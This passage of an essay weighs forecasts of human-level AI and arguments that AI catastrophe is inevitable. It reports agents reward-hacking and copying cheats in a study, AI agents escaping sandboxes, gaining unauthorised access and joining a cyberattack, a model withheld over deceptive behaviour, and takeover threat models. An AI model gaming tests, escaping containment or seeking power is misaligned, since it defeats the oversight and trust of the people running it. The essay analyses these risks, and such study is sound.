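Landgrebe and Smith also argue that when a system learns from data, good results on past data guarantee nothing about the future, because people and their surroundings keep changing. To show how averages can mislead, they borrow a gamble from economics that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over many players, the gain is 5% a round. Yet one win and one loss turn $100 into $90, so almost everyone who keeps playing loses about 5% a round. Landgrebe and Smith are right that the future can differ from the data, but people also learn from the past and have to act in a changed world, and they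 are intelligent without any such guarantee. It is hard to see why a machine would need one.

### Chalmers's argument and its missing date

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the argument from the brain one of its most careful statements. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
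3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

He used "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average person. He judged intelligence by behaviour alone, so the argument does not depend on whether the machine would be conscious. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its behaviour. "Before long" meant within centuries.

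Defeaters are things that stop people from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. The clause serves the same purpose as Clarke's condition that people must want a thing greatly enough, but Chalmers defined it more narrowly. He did not count everything that might prevent AI as a defeater, because that would have made the conclusion almost trivial. For example, if nobody ever works out how to emulate a brain, that makes premise 2 false and does not count as a defeater.

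Premise 2 also contains the argument's claim about timing. Chalmers supported it partly with the claim that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes. That is a claim about possibility in principle, and it would be just as true if the first emulation were ten thousand years away. His other support was that people keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no limit in sight. That trend bears on timing, but it doesn't establish whether the first emulation would come in 2050 or 2350.

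Chalmers's second argument was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. He acknowledged that evolution might have needed enormous luck. The record of life on Earth cannot rule this out, because only planets where evolution produced intelligence have anyone to make the argument.

Chalmers based his own odds on his general judgement of the field. He would have been surprised by human-level AI before about 2040, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. Others who thought such machines were possible gave very different dates. The statistician I. J. Good (1965) expected an ultra-intelligent machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) expected human-level AI by 2030. In 1996 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted runaway growth in machine intelligence by 2021, an estimate he later dropped.

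### Simon and Newell's ten years

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh what computers would do within ten years. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, and they published it the following year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). According to the wording in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, they based their dates on recent results and the speed of research. They therefore had more evidence than possibility in principle, but it covered only a couple of years of progress.

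| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Came true in 1976, 1996 or 2026, depending on what counts |
| A computer will write music that critics value | Hard to judge; in 1997 an audience mistook a program's piece for Bach |
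| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or statements about them | Still not the case |

None of the four predictions had come true by November 1967. The chess prediction came true almost 30 years late, with Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second. No computer of the 1960s came near that speed. Simon and Newell were right that a machine could win, but they could not have known how much computing it would take.

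It is harder to say when the theorem prediction came true, because computers took over the work of proof in stages:

- **1956:** The Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon had conceived with the programmer J. C. Shaw, proved theorems in elementary logic. *Allen Newell*, a biographical memoir, calls it the program usually thought of as the birth of AI. The theorems were already in a textbook.
- **1976:** Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map. They devised the strategy themselves and used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases.
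- **1989:** Clement Lam had by then used 3,000 hours on a Cray-1 supercomputer to show that a certain geometric structure does not exist. Nobody could check that much work by hand, as henry (1989) noted in *Computers in mathematical proofs*, a newsgroup post.
- **1996:** William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra from the 1930s, in about eight days. The program found the proof itself, but few mathematicians would call the result important.
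- **2024:** Google DeepMind's systems reached the standard of a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, on problems that people had already solved.
- **2026:** AI systems proved several of the most famous conjectures in mathematics and computer science.

One of these was VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. Both add up products that take one number from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. The signs allow shortcuts, so a computer can find the determinant of a large grid quickly. The theorem shows that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've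 been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on 23 November, both with versions for the proof checker Lean. Lance Fortnow, another computer scientist, called the theorem "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

Simon and Newell's forecast came true nine years late if checking cases counts as proving a theorem, 29 years late if the machine has to find the proof itself, and probably about 59 years late if the theorem also has to be clearly important.

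Other people predicted the same thing without a date. Fortune (1958) wrote that a computer might "someday" discover and prove a new theorem. According to Math Scholar's *Computer theorem prover verifies sophisticated new result*, the mathematician Paul Cohen thought computers would replace mathematicians at some point. Fortune was right, and Cohen may turn out to be, but neither forecast could have helped a student choose a career in 1958.

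*Are mathematicians in jeopardy* (2011), a joke post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, gave the most accurate date. It imagined an IBM machine claiming a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, on 22 February 2026. The post got this date by taking the gap between two of IBM's earlier successes, fifteen years and six days, and adding it to the date of the later one. A proof found with AI did arrive in November 2026, nine months after the imagined date. Extending a single gap is a poor way to forecast, so this was presumably luck, and it shows why one accurate forecast is not enough reason to trust a forecaster.

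### What the sceptics made of the delay

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out that no program could yet play even amateur chess, although Simon and Newell's deadline was only two years away. He was right about the deadline, but he also took quick early success followed by stagnation as a sign that the whole approach was reaching its limits. In 1967 he lost a game to a program called Mac Hack, and 30 years later Deep Blue beat the world's best player using the same general approach of searching through possible moves.

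Dreyfus did better on method. He believed people do not think by following explicit rules. But as Chalmers notes, he left open that the brain works mechanically in some other way, for instance as a network of simple connected units. The AI systems of 2026 are networks of that kind. Dreyfus had reason to doubt that explicit rules would produce intelligent machines, but the missed deadlines were poor evidence that no method would work.

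### Is human-level AI too hard to learn?

Some sceptics have a better argument than pointing to delays. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that human thinking is a form of computation, and that a program that thinks like a person is therefore possible in principle. But they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread", and offer a proof that finding such a program by learning from data would take an astronomical amount of time.

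They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than any real one:

- Dr Ingenia can collect as many examples as time allows of situations and of how people behave in them.
- The examples contain no errors.
- Any learning method is allowed, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
- A good enough program is certain to exist.
- The program only has to do slightly better than chance, and Dr Ingenia only needs a small probability of finding it.

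Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ the set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation s. Someone who guesses at random behaves in a human-like way with probability |Bₛ|/|B|. Dr Ingenia needs a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n),

where n measures how long a description the situations need. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

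The proof works by contradiction. It uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, which consists of examples labelled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to work out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this puzzle is NP-hard, which means that a fast solution to it would give fast solutions to a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Dr Ingenia could then solve the puzzle quickly by running the method on the labelled examples and testing the resulting program on fresh ones. If it beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if it kept failing, there almost certainly isn't one. Most computer scientists believe that the puzzle has no fast solution, and if they are right, Dr Ingenia's method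 cannot exist.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", and that it is false to call AGI inevitable in the foreseeable future.

### Guerzhoy's reply

The trouble is in the step from the puzzle back to people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof needs a method that can learn any pattern a computer can quickly generate examples of. Some of these patterns, such as the output of a good secret code, are hopeless to learn. Human behaviour is one particular pattern with a lot of structure. Chess players, for example, nearly always make legal moves. So a method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on secret codes.

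Guerzhoy shows what goes wrong without this distinction. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the labels on the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, the proof works just as well. Yet a neural network learned to label those photographs well in 2012. The same reasoning would also show that no computer could learn to tell dark pictures from light ones.

The 2012 network succeeded partly because its designers built in an assumption that suits photographs: the same small patterns can appear anywhere in a picture. Researchers call such an assumption an inductive bias. No bias helps with every possible pattern, but the right one can make a particular pattern easy to learn. Guerzhoy grants that researchers may never find a good enough bias for AGI, though nobody has proved that they won't.

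A defender of the proof could still argue that people can follow complicated algorithms, so some of their behaviour may be as hard to learn as a secret code. Guerzhoy replies that people have little working memory and do long calculations on paper. If the data include what they write down, the learning problem may become much easier.

I think Guerzhoy's reply to the proof succeeds, but it doesn't show that AGI is feasible, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim it does.

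Later systems cannot refute the theorem itself, which is about how the difficulty grows as situations become endlessly more complex. But they count against van Rooij and colleagues' conclusion that AI would remain "off by light-years" however much it improved. A system that proves VP ≠ VNP has done what mathematicians had failed to do for more than 40 years, so it is hardly a decoy in mathematics. Such systems also learn from more than examples of human behaviour. For instance, they can try proofs and find out from a checker which ones work.

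The worry about psychology is still valid, since a machine can match people's results and yet be a poor model of how people think. Van Rooij and colleagues are also right that anyone who calls AGI inevitable needs to show more than that it is possible.

### Seventy years of failure as evidence

Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to use very little evidence to estimate when AGI would arrive. He asked what someone could reasonably believe if they had been in isolation since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI. Each year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI has not arrived, but nothing about what the machines can do.

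The simplest version treats each calendar year as one attempt with a constant but unknown chance of success, as Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains. A classic rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of success after n failures at 1/(n + 2). But this would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Davidson therefore let the first year's chance be any number 1/N. After n failures, the chance for the next year is

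1/(N + n),

which is the slowly falling kind of hazard that makes an event certain but may keep everyone waiting for centuries.

Davidson's preferred value for the first year was 1/300. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Nothing had clearly met that standard by 2026, which makes 70 failed years. The chance for the next year is then 1/370, and the chance of ten more failures is

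369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379.

That leaves 10/379, or 2.6%, for AGI within ten years. In 1956 the same formula would have given 10/309, or 3.2%, for the first ten years. Seventy years of failure therefore lower the chance only slightly, and the starting value matters much more:

| Chance in the first year | Year by which AGI has even odds, as seen from 1956 | Chance in the next ten years, after 70 failures |
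|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 2005 | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 2055 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 2255 | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 2955 | 0.9% |

Possibility in principle does not determine the starting value, so Davidson looked at other projects. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list included only successes, he adjusted his estimate down to a 25% chance within a century, which corresponds to a starting value of 1/300. Well-known mathematical conjectures gave a higher figure, since about one in 170 of the unsolved ones is resolved each year. He considered all these comparisons weak and thought reasonable people could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

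Davidson put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 4% when he counted only calendar years. This is a crude measure of effort, because AI research now uses far more people and computers than it did in 1956. His estimate rose to 8% when he counted growth in research work instead, and to 15% when he counted growth in computing power. He then combined the three approaches, with an initial 10% chance that AGI will never come, and arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18% by 2036.

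### Forecasts that use measured progress

Davidson deliberately left out evidence of how capable AI systems already were and how fast they were improving, and he expected people to adjust his figures for it. Forecasters who use that evidence now give much earlier dates.

On 25 November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). An estimate that starts at 1/300 and is updated for each failed year gives about 0.3% for the same period. The two figures are for slightly different things, because Legg has used "minimal AGI" for a system that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, which is easier than matching any human at virtually everything, the standard behind the 0.3% figure.

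In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a harder milestone: AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on earlier questions, gave 2047. This assumption makes the dates earlier because it excludes futures in which the milestone comes after 2100 or never. On the other hand, the panel answered in April and May, before that autumn's mathematical proofs.

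Fusion forecasters could follow the triple product, but AI has no equally good measure. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of whether models can fix real software faults. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting scores on it. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model could not reliably solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions, which lowered scores, but models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, which raised them. When a newer test built partly from private code came out, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored more than 70% on the old one. Part of the gap arose because the newer problems were harder.

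A proof of VP ≠ VNP could not have come from memory, because no earlier proof existed. Such results are therefore better evidence of ability than most test scores. But progress in mathematics may run well ahead of progress in other work, because a computer can check a proof line by line and nobody can check a legal strategy or a business plan that way. In that case, Legg and the institute's panel could both be right. A machine that thinks about as well as an ordinary person could arrive by 2028, and one that beats nearly every professional could arrive two decades later.

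## Is a disaster certain if AI systems run for long enough?

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive use the invention version of the argument. The accident version is about what happens once such systems are running. It concerns misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues ends its makers or users did not intend. The argument goes like this:

1. Each advanced AI system has some chance every year of causing a catastrophe through misalignment.
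2. People will run many such systems and will never stop running them.
3. One catastrophe is enough, because nobody can undo it.
4. So a catastrophe will happen sooner or later.

Hellman's proof about nuclear war has the same form and the same gap, because its conclusion does not follow if the yearly risk falls fast enough.

### Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a blunt version of this argument. In 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how likely superintelligent AI was to destroy civilisation within a hundred years. According to the podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he replied that controlling such AI would take a "perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He said developers might do a good job with the next few models, but the systems keep learning and will eventually modify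 themselves, and some people will want to misuse them. He argued that the most complex software ever written would have to be free of bugs on the first try and stay that way for a century or more. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Our Guest Roman Yampolskiy Discusses*, he put the chance of building such a machine at "close to zero".

The comparison is misleading in one respect, because the laws of physics forbid perpetual motion but no known law forbids an AI system from staying safe. Rice's theorem, a related impossibility result in computer science, implies that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave safely. But engineers only need to check the programs they run, and they have proved some of these correct, including seL4, the core of an operating system. Nobody has come close to doing this for a large neural network, or even to writing down exactly what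 "safe" would mean for one. Yampolskiy may well be right that lasting safety is extremely hard, but he has not shown that it is impossible in principle.

*Designing for perpetual control* quotes his answer to the point about proofs. The software is "dynamically learning, changing, rewriting code indefinitely", so each new version would have to be as safe as the last, which makes the task much harder. However, a reader of the paper objected that humanity also keeps learning and changing, so the same logic would apply to it. Each generation raises another that may not share its values, and few people regard this as proof that humanity must destroy itself.

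An AI system can have bugs and still be safe, as long as none of them is catastrophic. Fridman pointed out that there is a big leap from a model doing something unintended to killing billions of people. Yampolskiy answered that today's systems do limited damage because their abilities are limited, and that the damage will grow as their abilities do.

According to Fridman, Yampolskiy puts the chance that AGI eventually destroys civilisation at 99.99% or higher. If 99.99% were the chance over a single century, and the risk were constant, it would be about 8.8% a year, and the chance of disaster would reach 50% within eight years. Anyone that pessimistic about this century must think that the danger is high from the start or soon will be. That claim needs its own evidence, because it doesn't rely on the length of the future.

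### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom's version of the argument is about inventions, not individual AI systems. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), he compared technological progress to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are helpful technologies, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, and it cannot put a ball back, because nobody knows how to uninvent things. In a thought experiment called "easy nukes", Bostrom considers what would have happened if people could have made nuclear bombs at home from ordinary materials.

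*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* states the hypothesis that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits the semianarchic default condition". In that condition, governments have little power to stop individuals from doing dangerous things or to solve problems together, and at least a few people want to cause destruction.

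In Bostrom's urn model, disaster is likely only if the urn contains a black ball. He did not claim to know that it does, but he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. If it does, his technological completion conjecture suggests that somebody will draw it, provided that research continues. The order of the draws also matters, because an engineered virus might be survivable if a vaccine is invented first. The "unless" clause also allows that stronger governance could prevent disaster. Bostrom therefore claimed less than the accident version does. He thought that a world governed as loosely as this one might be destroyed by its own inventions, but not that destruction was inevitable for every world.

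Superintelligent AI could be a black ball. It could also help people monitor and control other dangerous technologies, though this would greatly reduce privacy and freedom.

### A thousand systems with a 0.1% risk

How dangerous it is to run many AI systems depends on whether they fail separately. If there are N systems and each independently has a chance p of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is

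1 − (1 − p)^N.

If 1,000 systems each have a 0.1% chance of failing, independently of one another, the chance that at least one fails is 63%. But if they all share the same flaw, so that either all of them fail or none do, the chance is only 0.1%. The table includes two cases in between.

| How 1,000 systems fail | Chance of a failure within a year | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| All independently | 63% | more than 99.999% |
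| In 100 groups of 10 | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| In 10 groups of 100 | 1.0% | 63% |
| All together | 0.1% | 9.5% |

If one failure is enough for a catastrophe, linked failures reduce the danger because they make the first failure much rarer. But a catastrophe is still certain eventually if the yearly risk stays constant.

Linked failures raise the risk of a catastrophe that takes several failures at once. Suppose people can cope unless at least ten of the 1,000 systems fail in the same year. The chance of that is about one in ten million if the systems fail independently, but one in a thousand if they all fail together.

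Companies replace their models regularly, so no single model needs to run forever, but the number of systems may also grow with each replacement. If that number doubled every year, the risk from each system would have to fall by more than half every year to reduce the expected number of failures.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether AI agents pick up bad behaviour from each other. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The agents were instructed not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

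Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of each member's work, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

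A common instruction could also lead agents to cheat without any bad example. When Vaid told single agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 out of 68 cheated. Among agents that had an empty team record and were not told this, only 4 out of 68 cheated.

These results are evidence against treating the systems as independent, but they don't support the 0.1% figure either. A shared flaw makes systems fail at the same time without making failure more common. But when behaviour spreads by example, each agent still has its own chance of going wrong first, and others may then copy it. In the example of 1,000 systems, there could be a 63% chance each year that at least one fails, and a substantial chance that many others follow.

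The cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5, the one Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A warning from an honest agent also helped, though much less once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, and cheating on a faulty test is far less serious than a catastrophe. The study is good evidence that failures can be linked, but it provides little evidence about how often a serious one will start.

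The incidents AI companies reported in the summer of 2026 also suggest some common causes. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that every major AI lab had reported recent cyber incidents. The details varied. OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox, a closed testing environment, while Anthropic's gained unauthorised access after staff accidentally connected them to the internet.

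### Failures that leave a second chance

One failure is enough for a disaster only if nobody can recover from it. Yampolskiy contrasts superintelligence with ordinary computer security, where the victim of a hack can get a new password or credit card. He says "you only get one chance" with a risk to everybody's existence.

All known failures so far have been recoverable. In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and announced better security on 18 August. On 20 September, another agent gained unauthorised access to the internet, so OpenAI stopped training and running its most capable models (Jeremy Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, 2026). It resumed on 1 October after barring internet access while training those models, according to KSL's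 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

During the second pause, OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called this a delay, while Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, reported that the company had scrapped the release.

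*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused access to a model after staff who used it saw kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI then built new tests from those failures and added closer monitoring before restoring limited access. Someone who expects the risk to fall can cite this as evidence that the safety process works, because OpenAI noticed the failures and learned from them before anything irreversible happened.

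Someone who expects disaster can cite the same events. The August improvements did not prevent another escape about a month later. OpenAI published its account of learning from failures on 20 July, the same day it discovered its agents attacking Hugging Face. In October the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system. Perhaps the failures were recoverable only because the models were not yet capable of anything worse.

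I don't think these events can settle the question, because both sides would expect recoverable failures to come first. It would help to know whether the rate of serious incidents per use falls as models become more capable. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but that number alone cannot show a trend.

The two views imply very different long-run risks. Suppose the first serious incident has a 1% chance of being irrecoverable. If people learn enough from each incident to make the next one 10% less likely to be irrecoverable, the chance of ever having an irrecoverable incident is about 10%, even if incidents go on for ever. If growing AI abilities instead make each incident 10% more likely to be irrecoverable than the last, the cumulative chance passes 50% at the 22nd incident. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*,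 Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) expected the second pattern, with failures becoming steadily more frequent and more serious. Evolutionary pressure on AI, if it exists, would be another reason for the risk to rise.

### A level of risk that humanity can live with

The main reply to the accident version is that humanity may get through a dangerous period and then bring the risk down for good. This idea is often called the "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord called the goal existential security, a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. He put the total risk over the next hundred years at about one in six, and the risk from misaligned AI at about one in ten.

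If the risk started at one in six and halved every century, humanity would have a 70% chance of surviving indefinitely, the same as the Russian roulette player who keeps doubling the number of chambers. Humanity could also last a long time if the risk stopped falling at a low level. If it dropped to one in 1,000 per century and stayed there, humanity would have a 90% chance of getting through the next 10,000 years and could expect to last about 100,000. A catastrophe would still be certain eventually, but it could be too remote to affect most decisions.

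The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such a fall is likely. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he also showed how much depends on it. Suppose that every century carries the same risk r, and that each century humanity survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk is one in six every century, the expected value of the future is five centuries' worth. Removing this century's risk completely would raise it to six. The gain is always one century's worth, however high or low the risk is, because the later centuries remain as dangerous as before. The claim that getting through this century matters more than almost anything else therefore depends on the risk being much lower afterwards.

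They usually expect this because people may grow wiser, richer societies may spend more on safety, or settlements on other planets could survive a disaster on Earth. Thorstad thinks these reasons are too weak to support a fall as steep and quick as the argument requires. The last reason seems especially weak for AI, since a misaligned superintelligence could presumably follow people to other planets.

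His objection weakens an argument made by some of the people most worried about AI, but it doesn't show that AI is safer. If he is right that the risk won't fall much, the accident version becomes more plausible, although he also doubts the risk is as high as many people believe.

Well-aligned AI might be a better reason to expect lower risk. It could find security flaws before attackers do, watch other AI systems, and speed up vaccine design. Vaid's study offers a little evidence for this. In one experiment, the same model served as both the agents and the reviewer that checked their work. The agents often copied cheats, but the reviewer approved only one cheat out of 172, so the model was evidently much better at catching cheats than at resisting them. Still, catching the cheats did not fully contain them, since 59 of the 172 agents that saw the reviewed cheats went on to cheat.

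The possibility of using very powerful AI systems as guards doesn't mean that the first such systems will be safe, because they would have to be aligned before anyone could trust them in that role. The guards could also fail, and unless their risk of failure kept shrinking too, disaster would again be certain given enough time.

### Arguments with a deadline

Some arguments for worrying about AI do not depend on an unlimited future. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2070. He broke the events leading to it into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

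| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
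| This grows until humanity has lost nearly all its power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of these probabilities is about 5%. This is equivalent to a constant hazard of about 0.1% a year over the 49 years to 2070, but the estimate does not depend on what happens after 2070. Carlsmith later raised his figure to more than 10%.

Progress since 2021 has made the first two steps far more likely. Setting both to 100% and leaving the rest unchanged raises the total to about 10%. The other steps matter at least as much. Raising each of Carlsmith's first five original probabilities by ten percentage points gives a total of 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives just under 2%.

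Yudkowsky has criticised this kind of calculation for what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A cautious person gives every step a moderate probability and ends up with a tiny total, without noticing that the steps tend to happen together. This can happen, although Carlsmith tried to avoid it by making each probability conditional on the earlier steps. The advantage of Carlsmith's method is that a critic can say which number is wrong.

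Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a much stronger claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that if anybody builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone. They expect the first superintelligence to be enough, so their argument does not depend on thousands of systems or centuries of waiting.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from how developers make AI. Developers train a system by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, rather than writing its goals into the code, so they can't be sure what it will pursue in new circumstances. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People later invented sweeteners with almost no calories. They expect a superintelligence to end up with similarly strange goals. Very different goals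 call for the same means, such as resources and survival, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. They conclude that a superintelligence would have reason to take what people need to live, and would be capable enough to succeed.

Yudkowsky and Soares think developers could not fix this by trial and error, because they can test only systems too weak to take over, while the methods have to work on the first system strong enough to do so. The disagreement is largely about how well lessons from the weaker systems will carry over. OpenAI's July account gives Yudkowsky and Soares some support, since the company's tests missed failures that appeared when staff used the model for real work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also acknowledges how hard it is to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of ability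 brings new complexity.

If abilities grow gradually, developers may get many chances to correct mistakes on systems only slightly weaker than the first dangerous one, with help from AI they already have reason to trust. Yudkowsky and Soares have good reasons to fear that this will fail, but I don't think those reasons justify near certainty. Unlike a claim with no deadline, theirs could be refuted by a single superintelligence built with today's methods that left people alive.

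## Would selection turn every lasting AI against human needs?

If people can keep lowering the yearly risk from AI fast enough, a catastrophe may never happen. The philosopher Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, believe that people can't do this once machines can maintain themselves. They argue that natural selection would then favour machines that change the world to suit their own upkeep, and that nothing biological could live in the changed world. They call this substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the material something is made of. They apply the argument even to an AI that starts out sharing human values.

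### The steps of the argument

1. An AI becomes self-sufficient. Its machines mine the ore, make the chips and do the repairs without any help from people.
2. Its parts vary. Replacement hardware differs slightly from the original, the software learns new code, and old parts end up working together in new ways.
3. Some of these changes happen to help the changed parts last longer or multiply, so those parts become more common. Nobody has to intend this, including the AI.
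4. The conditions in which machines last and multiply best are deadly to living things.
5. No control system, however intelligent, can detect and correct all the changes that matter.
6. The environment therefore shifts towards what machines need until biological life dies out.

Will Petillo's summary, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, which Ellen helped to edit, makes the same argument in nine steps. It states the fifth step above more exactly: an AI would need more control to preserve its goals against evolution than any system can have. Petillo's follow-up, *Lenses of Control*, identifies this claim as the main point of disagreement. Petillo aimed only to show that the theory is plausible and did not prove the claim about control.

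Landry and Ellen are more confident. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts on the theory, claims that a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life is impossible in principle. Landry has estimated that the process would take less than 500 years. But Remmelt Ellen (2024) acknowledged in *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* that nobody had yet proved in mathematical notation that such an AI cannot be contained. Landry's version used computer programs and a specialised analytical language that other researchers could not easily check.

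The step about deadly conditions is weaker than it looks. In *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of a longer work by Landry, Roman Yen notes that carbon compounds generally react between −100 and 500°C, and silica between 500 and 3,000°C. But those are conditions for making chips, which run well at temperatures that suit people. Chip factories already operate near towns, with the heat and poisons kept inside. Machines and living things would come into serious conflict only if the machinery kept expanding into the places where people live. A critic commenting on Ellen's *The Control Problem* asked why it would expand there when machines would have the rest of the solar system to work with. Ellen replied that the theory isn't about what robots decide to do. That is a fair correction, but the argument then depends entirely on selection.

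### Common means and common needs

Like the selection argument, instrumental convergence predicts that very different machines will behave alike, but the reason it gives is that their goals require the same means, such as resources and survival. Steve Omohundro (2008) described this tendency in *The Basic AI Drives*, and Bostrom (2012) developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will*.

Here the system chooses the means because it predicts they will serve its goal. Substrate-needs convergence doesn't require that foresight. A component that happens to draw more power and make more copies of itself will spread even if it has no goals.

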